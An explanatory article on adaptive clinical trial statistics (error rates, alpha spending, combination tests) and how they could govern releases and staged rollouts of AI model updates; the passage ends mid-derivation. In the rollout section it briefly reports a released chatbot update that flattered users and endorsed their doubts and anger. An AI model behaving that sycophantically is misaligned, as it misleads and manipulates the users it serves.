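# Controlling error in adaptive AI decisions with the statistics of adaptive clinical trials

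## False positives and why adaptation multiplies them

An adaptive clinical trial is a medical experiment in which investigators may change parts of the design, such as the number of patients or the choice of doses, in response to the results so far. This flexibility can shorten a trial and reduce the number of patients who receive an inferior treatment, but it also raises the chance of a false positive, a declaration that a treatment works when it does not. Statisticians have spent decades developing designs that keep this chance below a limit set before the trial starts, and drug regulators accept results from such designs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They replace a released system with new versions, or let it keep learning from the data it handles, and for each change they must judge from limited evidence whether the new behavior is better, or at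 least no worse. How much trial statistics can help them depends on exactly what those methods guarantee, which is easiest to see in a trial with two groups of patients.

### One trial, one test

Between June 1972 and October 1974, doctors compared two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. One group, or arm, received cytoxan and prednisone (CP), and the other received the same drugs plus vincristine (CVP). Tumors shrank in 23 of 67 patients on CP (34%) and 31 of 59 on CVP (53%), according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978).

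The gap could come from the third drug, or from which patients happened to end up in each arm. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the claim that the investigators hope to refute, which here is that both combinations shrink tumors equally often. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. For the lymphoma data it is about 0.04. By convention, investigators reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05 in a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true. The American Statistical Association warns against that reading in *The ASA Statement on p values*, because the p-value describes how well the data fit a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is.

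A false positive, or type I error, occurs when investigators reject a null hypothesis that is true. Statisticians call the limit on its probability alpha. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), describes a one-sided alpha of 2.5% as typical for drug trials, which matches the favorable half of a two-sided 5%. A null hypothesis can be true in many ways (a drug may have no effect or a harmful one), and in the same guidance the FDA treats the type I error probability as the highest rate of false rejection across all of them.

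The opposite mistake is a false negative, or type II error, in which the treatment works but the trial fails to show it. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. A trial with about 63 patients in each arm, close to the size of the lymphoma trial, would detect a true rise in response from 35% to 55% only a little more than 60% of the time. Power depends on how large an effect the planners assume. In eight of the 40 cancer trials in a survey Pocock described, planners assumed a 100% difference in median survival or disease-free time and calculated that they needed only 30 to 50 patients per treatment. A trial of that size would probably miss a smaller benefit.

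Most trials also measure more than one outcome. If the lymphoma investigators had tested tumor response, survival and toxicity separately, each at the 5% level, they would have had three chances to find a difference that was not there. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. With three independent tests and no real differences, this rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests.

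### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

The 5% limit on false positives holds when investigators test once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. In the 1970s, however, investigators in 33 of the 40 trials in Pocock's survey had examined the results while the trial was running, and of the 38 who answered a question about rules for stopping early, 22 had none. Any such examination is an interim analysis. Investigators have good reasons to do one, such as to stop giving patients the worse of two cancer treatments sooner. But the false positive rate rises above 5% if they apply the ordinary threshold at every look and stop as soon as a result crosses it.

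Pocock supposed that the investigators had analyzed the lymphoma data five times, after roughly every 25 patients. The test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.20, 0.34, 0.84, 0.07 and 0.04. The two arms looked almost identical in November 1973, but eleven months later the difference would have been called significant. Each look is another opportunity for a low p-value to arise by chance. The middle column below gives Pocock's calculations of the accumulated risk of a false positive, for equally spaced looks at a two-sided 5% level with no true difference. The right-hand column gives the risk if every test used entirely separate data, which is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k tests.

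| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive, looking repeatedly at one growing set of data | Chance of at least one false positive, using separate data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |

The middle column goes back to work by Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe in 1969. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* credits them with the more exact values of 14.2% for five looks, 37.4% for 100 and 53.0% for 1,000. With unlimited looks, the probability reaches 100%. Even some authoritative sources misstate these figures. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, gives a rate close to 19% for five interim analyses, but that is the rate for ten looks.

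The case of two looks shows where the extra error comes from. Let Z₁ be the standardized difference between the arms at the halfway point and Z₂ the same quantity at the end. A two-sided test at 5% rejects when the value lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. The total chance of a false positive is

P(|Z₁| ≥ 1.96) + P(|Z₁| < 1.96 and |Z₂| ≥ 1.96) ≈ 0.050 + 0.033 = 0.083.

The first term alone uses up the whole 5%. The second is the probability that a trial doesn't cross the threshold at the interim analysis but does at the final one. It is smaller than 5% because the final analysis includes the data from the first half, which makes Z₁ and Z₂ positively correlated, so some of the trials that would have crossed at the end had already crossed at the interim. This overlap explains why the middle column rises more slowly than the right-hand one.

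Early results are also unstable, so a chance difference can look impressive. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which patients in both arms had the same 30% chance of success. At 41% of the way through, with 143 patients per arm, one arm had 29 successes and the other had 45, with a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the arms still differed by 16 successes, but the difference was then only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212. Investigators who stopped at the first significant result would have reported a benefit that did not exist.

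McPherson presented the problem to practicing doctors in a two-page note in 1974. The note contained a short table of inflated error rates and a table of stricter thresholds to correct them, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. For five looks, Pocock's version of the correction requires a p-value below 0.0158 at each look. The lymphoma result, at 0.04, does not meet that threshold, and Pocock called the apparent superiority of CVP "interesting but inconclusive." Other ways of dividing the permitted error among looks, known as alpha spending, came later.

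Software companies have the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page or advertisement to different users. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explains that stopping a test early can save money and get a product to market sooner, but there is a risk that a team will stop when a metric is positive and continue when it is negative. A/B dashboards can update with every visitor, so a careless team can check the results hundreds of times, compared with five times for a trial committee.

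### Planned adaptation and unplanned amendment

Trials can also adapt in ways other than stopping early. Suppose that halfway through, investigators compare the effect in all patients with the effect in a subgroup, and continue with whichever looks larger. The FDA points out that if the final test reuses the data that guided this choice, at the ordinary threshold, its error exceeds the nominal level. The investigators ran no extra formal test, but choosing the larger effect tends to favor the group whose results were inflated by chance, and the final test then counts that inflation as evidence. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates the requirements of drug regulators, also warns in its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) that enlarging a trial based on the interim treatment effect can more than double the type I error probability if the analysis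 ignores the change.

Changing a trial partway through can raise the false positive rate if the change depends on how the arms compare. If investigators adjust the sample size after checking only how variable the outcomes are across all patients combined, the rate usually stays close to its intended level. Changes prompted by news from outside the trial, such as a safety finding in another study, do not affect the rate either, provided that the people making them have not seen how the arms compare.

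The FDA and the International Council for Harmonisation reserve the term "adaptive design" for changes that the investigators planned in advance. The council's draft requires the plan to be in the protocol before the trial begins. The FDA's definition requires it before anyone compares the arms, though the agency wants it settled before the start in nearly all cases. An error rate is the frequency of errors over imagined repetitions of the same trial, including those in which the data came out differently. If the protocol states in advance what the investigators may do at each interim result and how they will analyze the data, a statistician can work through those repetitions and count the false positives. If a committee drops a treatment arm without a plan because of a surprising result, nobody knows what it would have done with other data, so the statistician can't do this calculation.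 An unplanned change may still be right, especially when patients are at risk, but the investigators can no longer easily claim a 5% error rate.

### Two questions about a system that changes

A program that reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show pneumonia follows a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes (the image) to the action it takes (flag or no flag). If the program is locked, its policy never changes after release. A periodically updated program changes with each new version, perhaps every three months. A continuously learning program changes with every batch of new images and diagnoses, so its policy on Friday may differ from Monday's.

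Testing a locked program resembles the standard textbook case that Birnbaum (1977) recalls in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory*, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample and then decides whether to put the whole batch on the market. The lamps on sale come from the same batch as the sample. A program that changes after its test is no longer the program that was tested, so two questions that have the same answer for lamps can have different answers for the program.

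One question is whether the learning policy works. A hospital group could randomly assign half its clinics to use the continuously learning program for a year while the other half worked without it, then compare patient outcomes. This would test the starting model together with the method by which it learns. There would be one null hypothesis and one final test, no matter how often the model changed during the year.

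The other is whether each successive version may be released. Each version is tested against its own null hypothesis, usually that the update is worse than the current version by more than a margin, the largest loss of performance that the decision-makers will tolerate. Rejecting this hypothesis clears the update for release, so a false positive releases a harmful change and a false negative blocks a useful one. If the null hypothesis were only that the update brings no improvement, a false positive might release something useless but harmless.

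Answering one question does not answer the other. A program can improve care over a year and still have run a dangerous version for three weeks. Conversely, every version can pass a comparison with its immediate predecessor while the small losses that each comparison tolerates add up, a decline known as bio-creep.

Errors also multiply faster with the second question. Suppose a developer proposes 20 updates, each just bad enough to satisfy the null hypothesis, and tests each one once, at 5%, on fresh data. The right-hand column of the table gives a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developer also looks at the data for each update five times without correction, the chance that each one passes rises to 14%, and the chance that at least one passes rises to about 95%.

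### What a statistical certificate would mean

Most of these methods are based on the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis is true. They instead offered rules of behavior that ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." Such guarantees are called frequentist because they concern how often a procedure errs over repeated use.

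For an AI update, such a certificate could read: "If this update were worse than the version it replaces by more than the margin, our procedure would have approved it with probability at most 5%." This limits the procedure's chance of approving such an update, but does not give the probability that this version is safe. The limit holds only if the developer followed the procedure as written and the test data resembled the conditions of use.

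The difference can be large in practice. The textbook chapter *Error control* works through 200 studies with an alpha of 5% and 80% power, in which the null hypothesis is true half the time. They yield 5 false positives and 80 true ones, so about 6% of the positive results are wrong. If the same test were applied to 200 AI updates, of which only 20 were acceptable, it would approve 16 of those and up to 9 of the 180 bad ones. As many as 36% of the approved updates would then be harmful, although every certificate would be correct. This percentage is higher because a smaller share of the updates the developer submits are acceptable.

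Bayesian statisticians see this as a reason to aim instead for the probability of error for the specific data at hand. *Error Rate Schmerror Rate*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, treats this as a more ambitious goal, though it grants that good long-run performance is comforting. Calculating that probability requires stating how probable it was, before the test, that the update was harmful, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree about that. A limit on type I error doesn't require them to agree. It also suits a regulator better than a hospital, because it controls errors over the long run, and the regulator rules on hundreds of applications while the hospital will run one version on its own patients.

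We can't determine where to set the limit from statistics alone either. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, where the answer depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine. A 5% chance of releasing a harmful update may be tolerable for a program that sorts appointment requests but far too high for one that sets insulin doses. With the same amount of data, however, a stricter alpha reduces power, so more of the useful updates fail to gain approval, including repairs to faults in software already in use.

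## Alpha spending: dividing one error budget over many looks

In a group sequential design, investigators can look at a trial's data a limited number of times. Each look uses a stricter threshold than a single test would need, so that the overall chance of a false positive stays within alpha. The statistician treats alpha as a budget and decides beforehand how much of it each look may use.

### Calculating the thresholds

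Let Zₖ be the standardized difference between the arms at look k, computed from all the data so far. If the null hypothesis is true, each Zₖ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Zₖ are correlated because the looks share data. If the looks are equally spaced, the correlation between Zⱼ and a later Zₖ is √(j/k), which is 0.45 for the first and fifth looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. These facts determine the joint distribution of the statistics, which describes how likely each possible sequence of results is when there is no true difference.

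From the joint distribution a statistician can work out, for any set of thresholds c₁ to c₅, how likely the trial is to cross for the first time at each look. A trial can cross for the first time only once, so the total type I error is the sum of these probabilities, and the thresholds must satisfy

P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁) + P(|Z₁| < c₁, |Z₂| ≥ c₂) + … + P(|Z₁| < c₁, …, |Z₄| < c₄, |Z₅| ≥ c₅) = 0.05.

With two looks and the ordinary threshold of 1.96, the sum was 0.083. Raising both thresholds to 2.18 lowers it to 0.05, of which the first look uses 0.029 and the second 0.021. Most designs have no simple formula for the thresholds, so a computer calculates the probabilities numerically and adjusts the thresholds until the sum equals the error budget.

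Many sets of thresholds satisfy the equation. Pocock proposed in 1977 that the threshold be the same at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed two years later that it start very high and fall, following the formula 2.04 × √(5/k) for five looks. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, compare the two boundaries for a two-sided alpha of 5%:

| Look | Pocock: Z needed | Equivalent p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: Z needed | Equivalent p-value |
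|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule makes a trial more likely to stop early but requires a much stronger result if the trial runs to the end. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes early stopping rare and leaves the last test almost as lenient as an ordinary one. The lymphoma trial ended with a Z of about 2.06, which fell short of Pocock's threshold but would just have passed O'Brien and Fleming's. Investigators who picked the boundary after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion, so they must choose it in advance.

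Most trials with a single main outcome now use the O'Brien-Fleming shape, according to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025). Stopping a trial early leaves less information about a drug's benefits and risks, and the high early threshold compensates by requiring a large observed effect. The FDA estimates that one interim analysis at the halfway point, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, reduces a trial's average size by about 15% when the treatment works as well as the planners assumed.

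### Looks at unplanned times

Both rules require investigators to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, showed how awkward these requirements could be. It compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and an independent board planned to review the deaths seven times using O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. At the sixth review, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings around its members' calendars, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. They also asked how the thresholds would have changed if the board had called an extra meeting.

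Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved this problem by fixing how fast the trial uses up alpha rather than when the looks happen. They measure progress by the information fraction, t, which is the information collected so far divided by the total expected at the end. Information is the precision of the estimated effect, defined as the inverse of its variance. In a simple comparison of averages, t is the number of patients observed divided by the target number. In a survival trial, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, because patients who are still alive add little to the comparison.

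An alpha spending function α(t) gives the total alpha a trial may have spent by information fraction t. It starts at 0, never decreases, and reaches alpha at t = 1. At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the probability of first crossing a threshold at that look equals the increase in α(t) since the last look.

Lan and DeMets gave one function that closely reproduces the O'Brien-Fleming boundary and another that resembles Pocock's. For a one-sided test they are

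O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_{α/2} is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. The first formula comes from treating the accumulating difference between the arms as a random path that starts at zero, with a fixed horizontal line as the boundary. Once the path has touched the line, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time. The chance that it has touched the line by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is above the line at time t, and placing the line at z_{α/2} makes the chance equal to alpha at t = 1. Lan and DeMets chose the Pocock-type formula for its simplicity and its close match to Pocock's thresholds. A third function, αt, spends alpha evenly and gives thresholds between the two.

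Suppose a trial has a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and one interim analysis at half the information. For the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, z_{α/2} is 2.241, and dividing it by √0.5 gives 3.170. The alpha spent at the interim analysis is then 2 − 2Φ(3.170), or about 0.0015. For the Pocock-type function, it is 0.025 × ln(1.859), or about 0.0155.

| | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
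| Alpha spent at the halfway look | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |
| Z needed at the halfway look | 2.96 | 2.16 |
| Alpha left for the final look | 0.0235 | 0.0095 |
| Z needed at the final look | 1.97 | 2.20 |

A trial of whether eradicating the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* prevents new tumors after stomach cancer surgery uses this O'Brien-Fleming-type design. Its protocol, *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*, plans one interim analysis at half of the 66 expected events, with two-sided thresholds of 0.003 at that analysis and 0.049 at the final one (Z of 2.96 and 1.97). The investigators will recalculate the thresholds from the actual number of events. For example, if 40 events had occurred by the interim analysis instead of 33, t would be 0.61 and the first threshold would rise to about 0.008.

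This recalculation works because the threshold at any look depends only on the looks up to that point. The statistician needs the alpha spent so far and the correlation between the current statistic and the earlier ones, and both are known at the time. Suppose the committee in the worked example adds a look at 75% of the information because recruitment is slow. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows a total of 0.0097 by then, of which 0.0081 is available for the new look, and 0.0153 remains for the end. The threshold at the halfway look does not change, and the total is still 0.025.

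The guarantee fails if the committee uses the size of the observed effect to decide when to look next. Any schedule fixed in advance has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, averaged over all possible interim data. But for a particular interim result, one schedule may leave a higher chance of a later false positive than another. A committee that has seen the effect can pick the schedule with the higher chance every time, which raises the average above 2.5%. According to DeMets and Lan, deliberately exploiting this can double the type I error probability in the worst case. With the commonly used spending functions, the increase is slight, even if a committee more than doubles the frequency of its looks when it sees a strong trend.

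The FDA still considers a result close to the boundary an inappropriate reason to hold the next look early. It asks sponsors to set a target number of looks and an approximate schedule, and to base any change on something unrelated to the treatment effect, such as the enrollment rate. A software team would probably find this harder than a trial board would, because the team may see the estimated effect on a dashboard every day. The team could have a program run the tests on fixed dates and hide the estimated effect between those dates.

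### Stopping for futility

Trials may also stop for futility, meaning that the treatment looks unlikely to succeed. A futility rule can only remove chances to declare success, so by itself it lowers the type I error. It also lowers power, because some treatments that start badly would have succeeded if the trial had continued.

A binding futility rule obliges the investigators to stop, and the statistician uses the type I error it saves to lower the efficacy threshold. Investigators may ignore a nonbinding rule, so the statistician sets the efficacy thresholds as if it didn't exist. The O'Brien-Fleming-type example could include a rule to stop for futility if Z is below 1 at the halfway look. If that rule were nonbinding, the final threshold would stay at 1.97, and the type I error would be about 2.0% if the investigators always obeyed the rule and at most 2.5% if they didn't. If it were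 binding, the final threshold could fall to about 1.86, using the full 2.5%, but the error would rise to about 3.2% if the investigators ignored the rule.

The ICH draft generally recommends nonbinding rules because the decision to stop a failing trial is seldom mechanical. A committee may want to continue because of encouraging safety data or a benefit on another outcome. A binding rule is also risky for the sponsor, because if a trial continues after meeting one, the FDA will probably treat it as having failed to show efficacy, whatever the final result.

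The shape of the boundary also affects stopping for futility, and can lead to opposite decisions on nearly identical evidence. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* retrospectively applied several group sequential designs to a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The O'Brien-Fleming design needed 702 patients and the Pocock design 838. The second interim analysis used the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two arms get worse or die, with a value below 1 favoring the new treatment. The ratio was 0.87 under the O'Brien-Fleming design, which allowed the trial to continue up to 0.88. It was 0.88 under the Pocock design, which had a limit of 0.85 and would have stopped the trial.

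### A staged rollout of an AI update

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, in what is known as a canary release, and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that this practice is standard for software but has had little formal treatment for machine learning models whose data are shifting. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria for such a release before deployment and warns against repeatedly inspecting a confidence interval designed for a single look. A spending function would meet both requirements, and *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* has already applied the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock types to A/B tests.

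Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind a customer service assistant and claim that the new version resolves more users' problems. The assistant serves 100,000 different people each week, and the current model resolves 70% of their problems. The company gives the new version to 1% of users in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third, and everyone after that. In each of the first three weeks, it compares these users with an equally large random group still using the old version.

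Equal groups matter because the share of users on the new version changes from week to week. If the third week brought easier questions, a comparison that pooled all users over the three weeks would favor the new version, which had most of its users in that week. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups distorts or reverses a comparison. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that uses equal groups for this reason. In its example, a rollout moves through 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users in five days.

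The assistant's rollout reaches its maximum information, 61,000 users in each group, at the end of the 50% stage. The 100% stage adds no information because no one is left on the old version to compare with. The table shows how two spending plans would work with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. "Gain needed" is the smallest observed rise in the resolution rate, in percentage points, that would support the claim of benefit at that stage.

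| End of stage | Users per group so far | Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: alpha spent | Gain needed | Pocock type: alpha spent | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.016 | Almost 0 | Out of reach | 0.0007 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 11,000 | 0.18 | 0.0000001 | 3.2 | 0.0067 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 61,000 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.54 |

The information fraction at each stage is very different from the percentage in the stage's name. Most of the evidence arrives in the third week, so the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan is in effect a single test at the end. The Pocock-type plan would let the company confirm a gain of 1.5 points at the 10% stage, and it raises the gain needed at the end only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54 points. In a trial with evenly spaced looks, that increase is much larger, so the usual preference for O'Brien-Fleming may not apply to rollouts of this kind.

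The plan limits the chance of a false claim of benefit to 2.5%, but it does not limit how many people receive a worse version, because the company can raise exposure from 1% to 10% and then to 50% without crossing any threshold. A drug trial usually ends when the results cross the boundary, whereas here exposure grows while the question is still open. The company therefore needs a separate test for harm that can raise an alarm in the first week. Uber's system tests for signs that a feature is making the app worse, not for whether the feature is a success. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that an early alarm is possible under a spending plan. Its spending function resembled O'Brien-Fleming's but was less strict at the start, and the trial ended with fewer than 10% of the expected events, when the drugs proved unexpectedly harmful.

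A rollback, which withdraws the new version and restores the old one, corresponds to stopping a trial for futility. If the thresholds for benefit do not assume any rollbacks, the company can roll back at any time and for any reason, such as slow responses or complaints, without raising the chance of a false claim. It should avoid a binding rollback rule for the same reason a drug sponsor should avoid a binding futility rule. But if it repairs the model and tries again, it is testing a new version and needs a further error budget to cover all the attempts.

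The calculation also assumed that every user appears only once. In practice many people return, and results from the same person resemble each other, so a thousand conversations contain less information than they would if each came from a different user. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a week of real Uber data by dividing users into two groups with no real difference and running a sequential test every hour. The false positive rate exceeded 5% when the test treated all observations as independent, and stayed below 5% when they adjusted the variance for repeated use by the same people. Their system makes this kind of adjustment with a method that needs to store only totals for groups of users, not every event. DeMets and Lan report that spending functions can still be used when successive data are not independent, though the thresholds are harder to calculate.

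A spending plan also can't protect against a harm that the company does not measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a small A/B test had looked good because users liked the model, and that the company had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company began a full rollback on Monday. A stricter alpha would not have helped, since the users in the test may really have preferred the new version. A slower staged rollout might have helped, if it had given staff time to notice the behavior while few people were exposed.

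Overlapping changes can also make harm harder to find. In spring 2026 Anthropic made three changes that worsened its coding assistant, Claude Code, each affecting different users at different times. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. For any change that might make the model less capable, the company promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues. A separate randomized comparison for each change would have shown which ones were responsible, if the company had measured the right outcomes and enough affected users had taken part.

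### Deployment without a planned end

A drug trial has a target size, but an AI service may run indefinitely, which leaves the information fraction without a denominator. A team that wants to use a spending function must choose an end point, either a number of users in the comparison, as in the example, or a date. When the total information is unknown, DeMets and Lan allow the fraction of calendar time elapsed to replace the information fraction, though the correlations between looks still come from the data collected so far. A team could therefore plan a four-week comparison without knowing how many people would use the assistant.

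Once the comparison reaches its planned end, α(t) equals alpha and the error budget is used up, so every later test adds to the error. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the false positive rate was 7–8% instead of 5% when the sample outgrew the planned maximum. When the sample fell short, the rate was only 1–3% because part of the budget went unused, and power fell too. Spotify nevertheless uses Lan-DeMets spending for its experiments, most of which last a few weeks at most and produce data in daily batches.

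Many AI releases may be too short-lived for the lack of an end point to matter. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported data from the cloud company Vercel in which most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. At that pace, the harder problem may be collecting enough information about one version before the next replaces it.

For a version that stays in service, the company could keep a small group of users on the old model after the rollout and continue the comparison. If 5% of users kept the old model and analysts compared the groups within each week, the comparison would gain information about a fifth as fast as with an even split. Pocock's constant threshold would not be safe here, because with unlimited looks Z eventually crosses any constant threshold. Anytime-valid inference uses thresholds that remain valid however many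 times analysts look, but it needs stronger evidence for the same conclusion. In Spotify's simulations, group sequential tests with a correctly planned sample size detected a moderate effect about 90% of the time, compared with 67–77% for anytime-valid methods.

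## Combination tests: changing the design midway without losing the guarantee

A group sequential trial may stop early, but otherwise it continues as planned. Investigators who have seen interim results often want to make other changes, such as recruiting extra patients because the effect looks smaller than they assumed, dropping the weaker of two doses, or continuing only with the patients who seem to benefit. A spending function doesn't cover these changes, because its thresholds assume that the amount of later data does not depend on the effect seen so far. A combination test allows such changes by taking a separate p-value from each stage of the trial and merging the p-values with a formula that the investigators fixed before the start.

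### How far an ordinary test can go wrong

Suppose a trial has two stages and one final test at a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. Let Z₁ be the standardized difference between the arms among first-stage patients, and Z₂ the difference among second-stage patients alone (not, as with alpha spending, among all patients so far). If the second stage has r times as many patients as the first, the ordinary test pools everyone and declares success when

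(Z₁ + √r × Z₂) / √(1 + r) ≥ 1.96.

With r fixed in advance, the false positive rate is 2.5%. But investigators who choose r after seeing Z₁ can pick the value that makes success most likely even if the treatment does nothing. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger worked out this worst case in 1995:

- If Z₁ is already 1.96 or more, stop and declare success.
- If Z₁ is zero or negative, recruit so many new patients that the first stage hardly counts. The chance of a false positive is then close to 2.5%, as if the trial had started again.
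- If Z₁ lies in between, set r to (1.96/Z₁)² − 1. The trial then succeeds when Z₂ exceeds √(1.96² − Z₁²).

For example, if Z₁ is 0.5, the worst choice is a second stage about 14 times as large as the first, which gives a 2.9% chance of a false positive, compared with 1.2% for a second stage of equal size. On a graph of Z₂ against Z₁, the third rule's boundary for success is a quarter circle of radius 1.96, and every point outside it with both values positive counts as a success. The probability of a point falling in that region is a quarter of e^(−1.96²/2), or 3.7%. The other two rules add 2.5%, for a total of 6.2%.

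*Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) extended the calculation to other changes. If the investigators can also alter the share of new patients assigned to each arm, the worst-case type 1 error rate rises to 10.6%. If they start with two treatments, keep the one that looks better and don't correct for the choice, it reaches 14.7%.

A real committee would be unlikely to follow such a rule, and some changes are harmless even with an ordinary test. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate* (Broberg, 2013) cites a 2004 proof that investigators may enlarge a trial if its conditional power exceeds 50%. Conditional power is the probability that the trial will succeed given the results so far, calculated here by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. With two planned stages of equal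 size, it exceeds 50% when Z₁ exceeds 1.39. At that value the worst-case formula gives an r of 1, which is the planned size, and for any higher Z₁ the worst-case r is smaller. Adding patients therefore moves the trial away from the worst case. But this exception covers only increases in size after good results, and investigators must stay within those limits.

### Merging p-values from separate stages

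Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne proposed a more general solution in 1994, using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher had devised for combining independent tests. If the treatment has no effect, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and p-values from separate groups of patients are independent. The pair (p₁, p₂) is then a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The probability that the product p₁ × p₂ is at most c equals the area of the square below the curve p₂ = c/p₁, which is

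c + ∫ (c/u) du (from u = c to 1) = c(1 − ln c).

Setting this area to 0.025 gives c = 0.0038, so the trial succeeds if the product of its two p-values is 0.0038 or less. For an alpha of 0.05, c is 0.0087. The same formula gives an overall p-value for any product.

The inverse normal method converts each p-value back into a Z value and takes a weighted sum:

Z = w₁Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) + w₂Φ⁻¹(1 − p₂), where w₁² + w₂² = 1.

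Here Φ⁻¹(1 − p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Because the squared weights sum to 1, Z also has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and the usual threshold of 1.96 applies. Investigators usually set the squared weights in proportion to the planned sizes of the stages. If they then leave the design unchanged, the method gives the same answer as the ordinary test.

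Suppose the first stage gives a p-value of 0.10 and the second gives 0.02, and each stage has a weight of √0.5, or 0.707. The Z values are 1.28 and 2.05, so the combined Z is 0.707 × (1.28 + 2.05) = 2.36, and the overall p-value is about 0.009. Fisher's method gives a product of 0.002 and an overall p-value of 0.014. Both overall p-values are below 0.025, although the first stage alone gave only weak evidence.

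Either method tells the investigators at the interim analysis what they need from the second stage:

| First-stage p-value | Second-stage p-value needed, inverse normal with equal weights | Second-stage p-value needed, Fisher's product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.076 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Fisher's product is more sensitive to a single very small p-value, while the inverse normal method weighs evidence for and against the treatment equally. *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method* (2005) therefore calls the inverse normal method arguably better when both stages test the same hypothesis, and Fisher's when the hypothesis changes between them. It describes a blood pressure study in which the hypothesis changed. The first stage compared two medium doses and gave a p-value of 0.206. The second compared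 a higher dose with a placebo and gave 0.0178. The overall p-value was 0.024, which is significant at the 2.5% level, but this shows only that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false, not which one.

### Why nobody needs to know the rule for changing the design

The guarantee depends on one condition, which Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, call "p-clud". If the null hypothesis is true, then for any first-stage result and any number u between 0 and 1,

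P(p₂ ≤ u | p₁) ≤ u.

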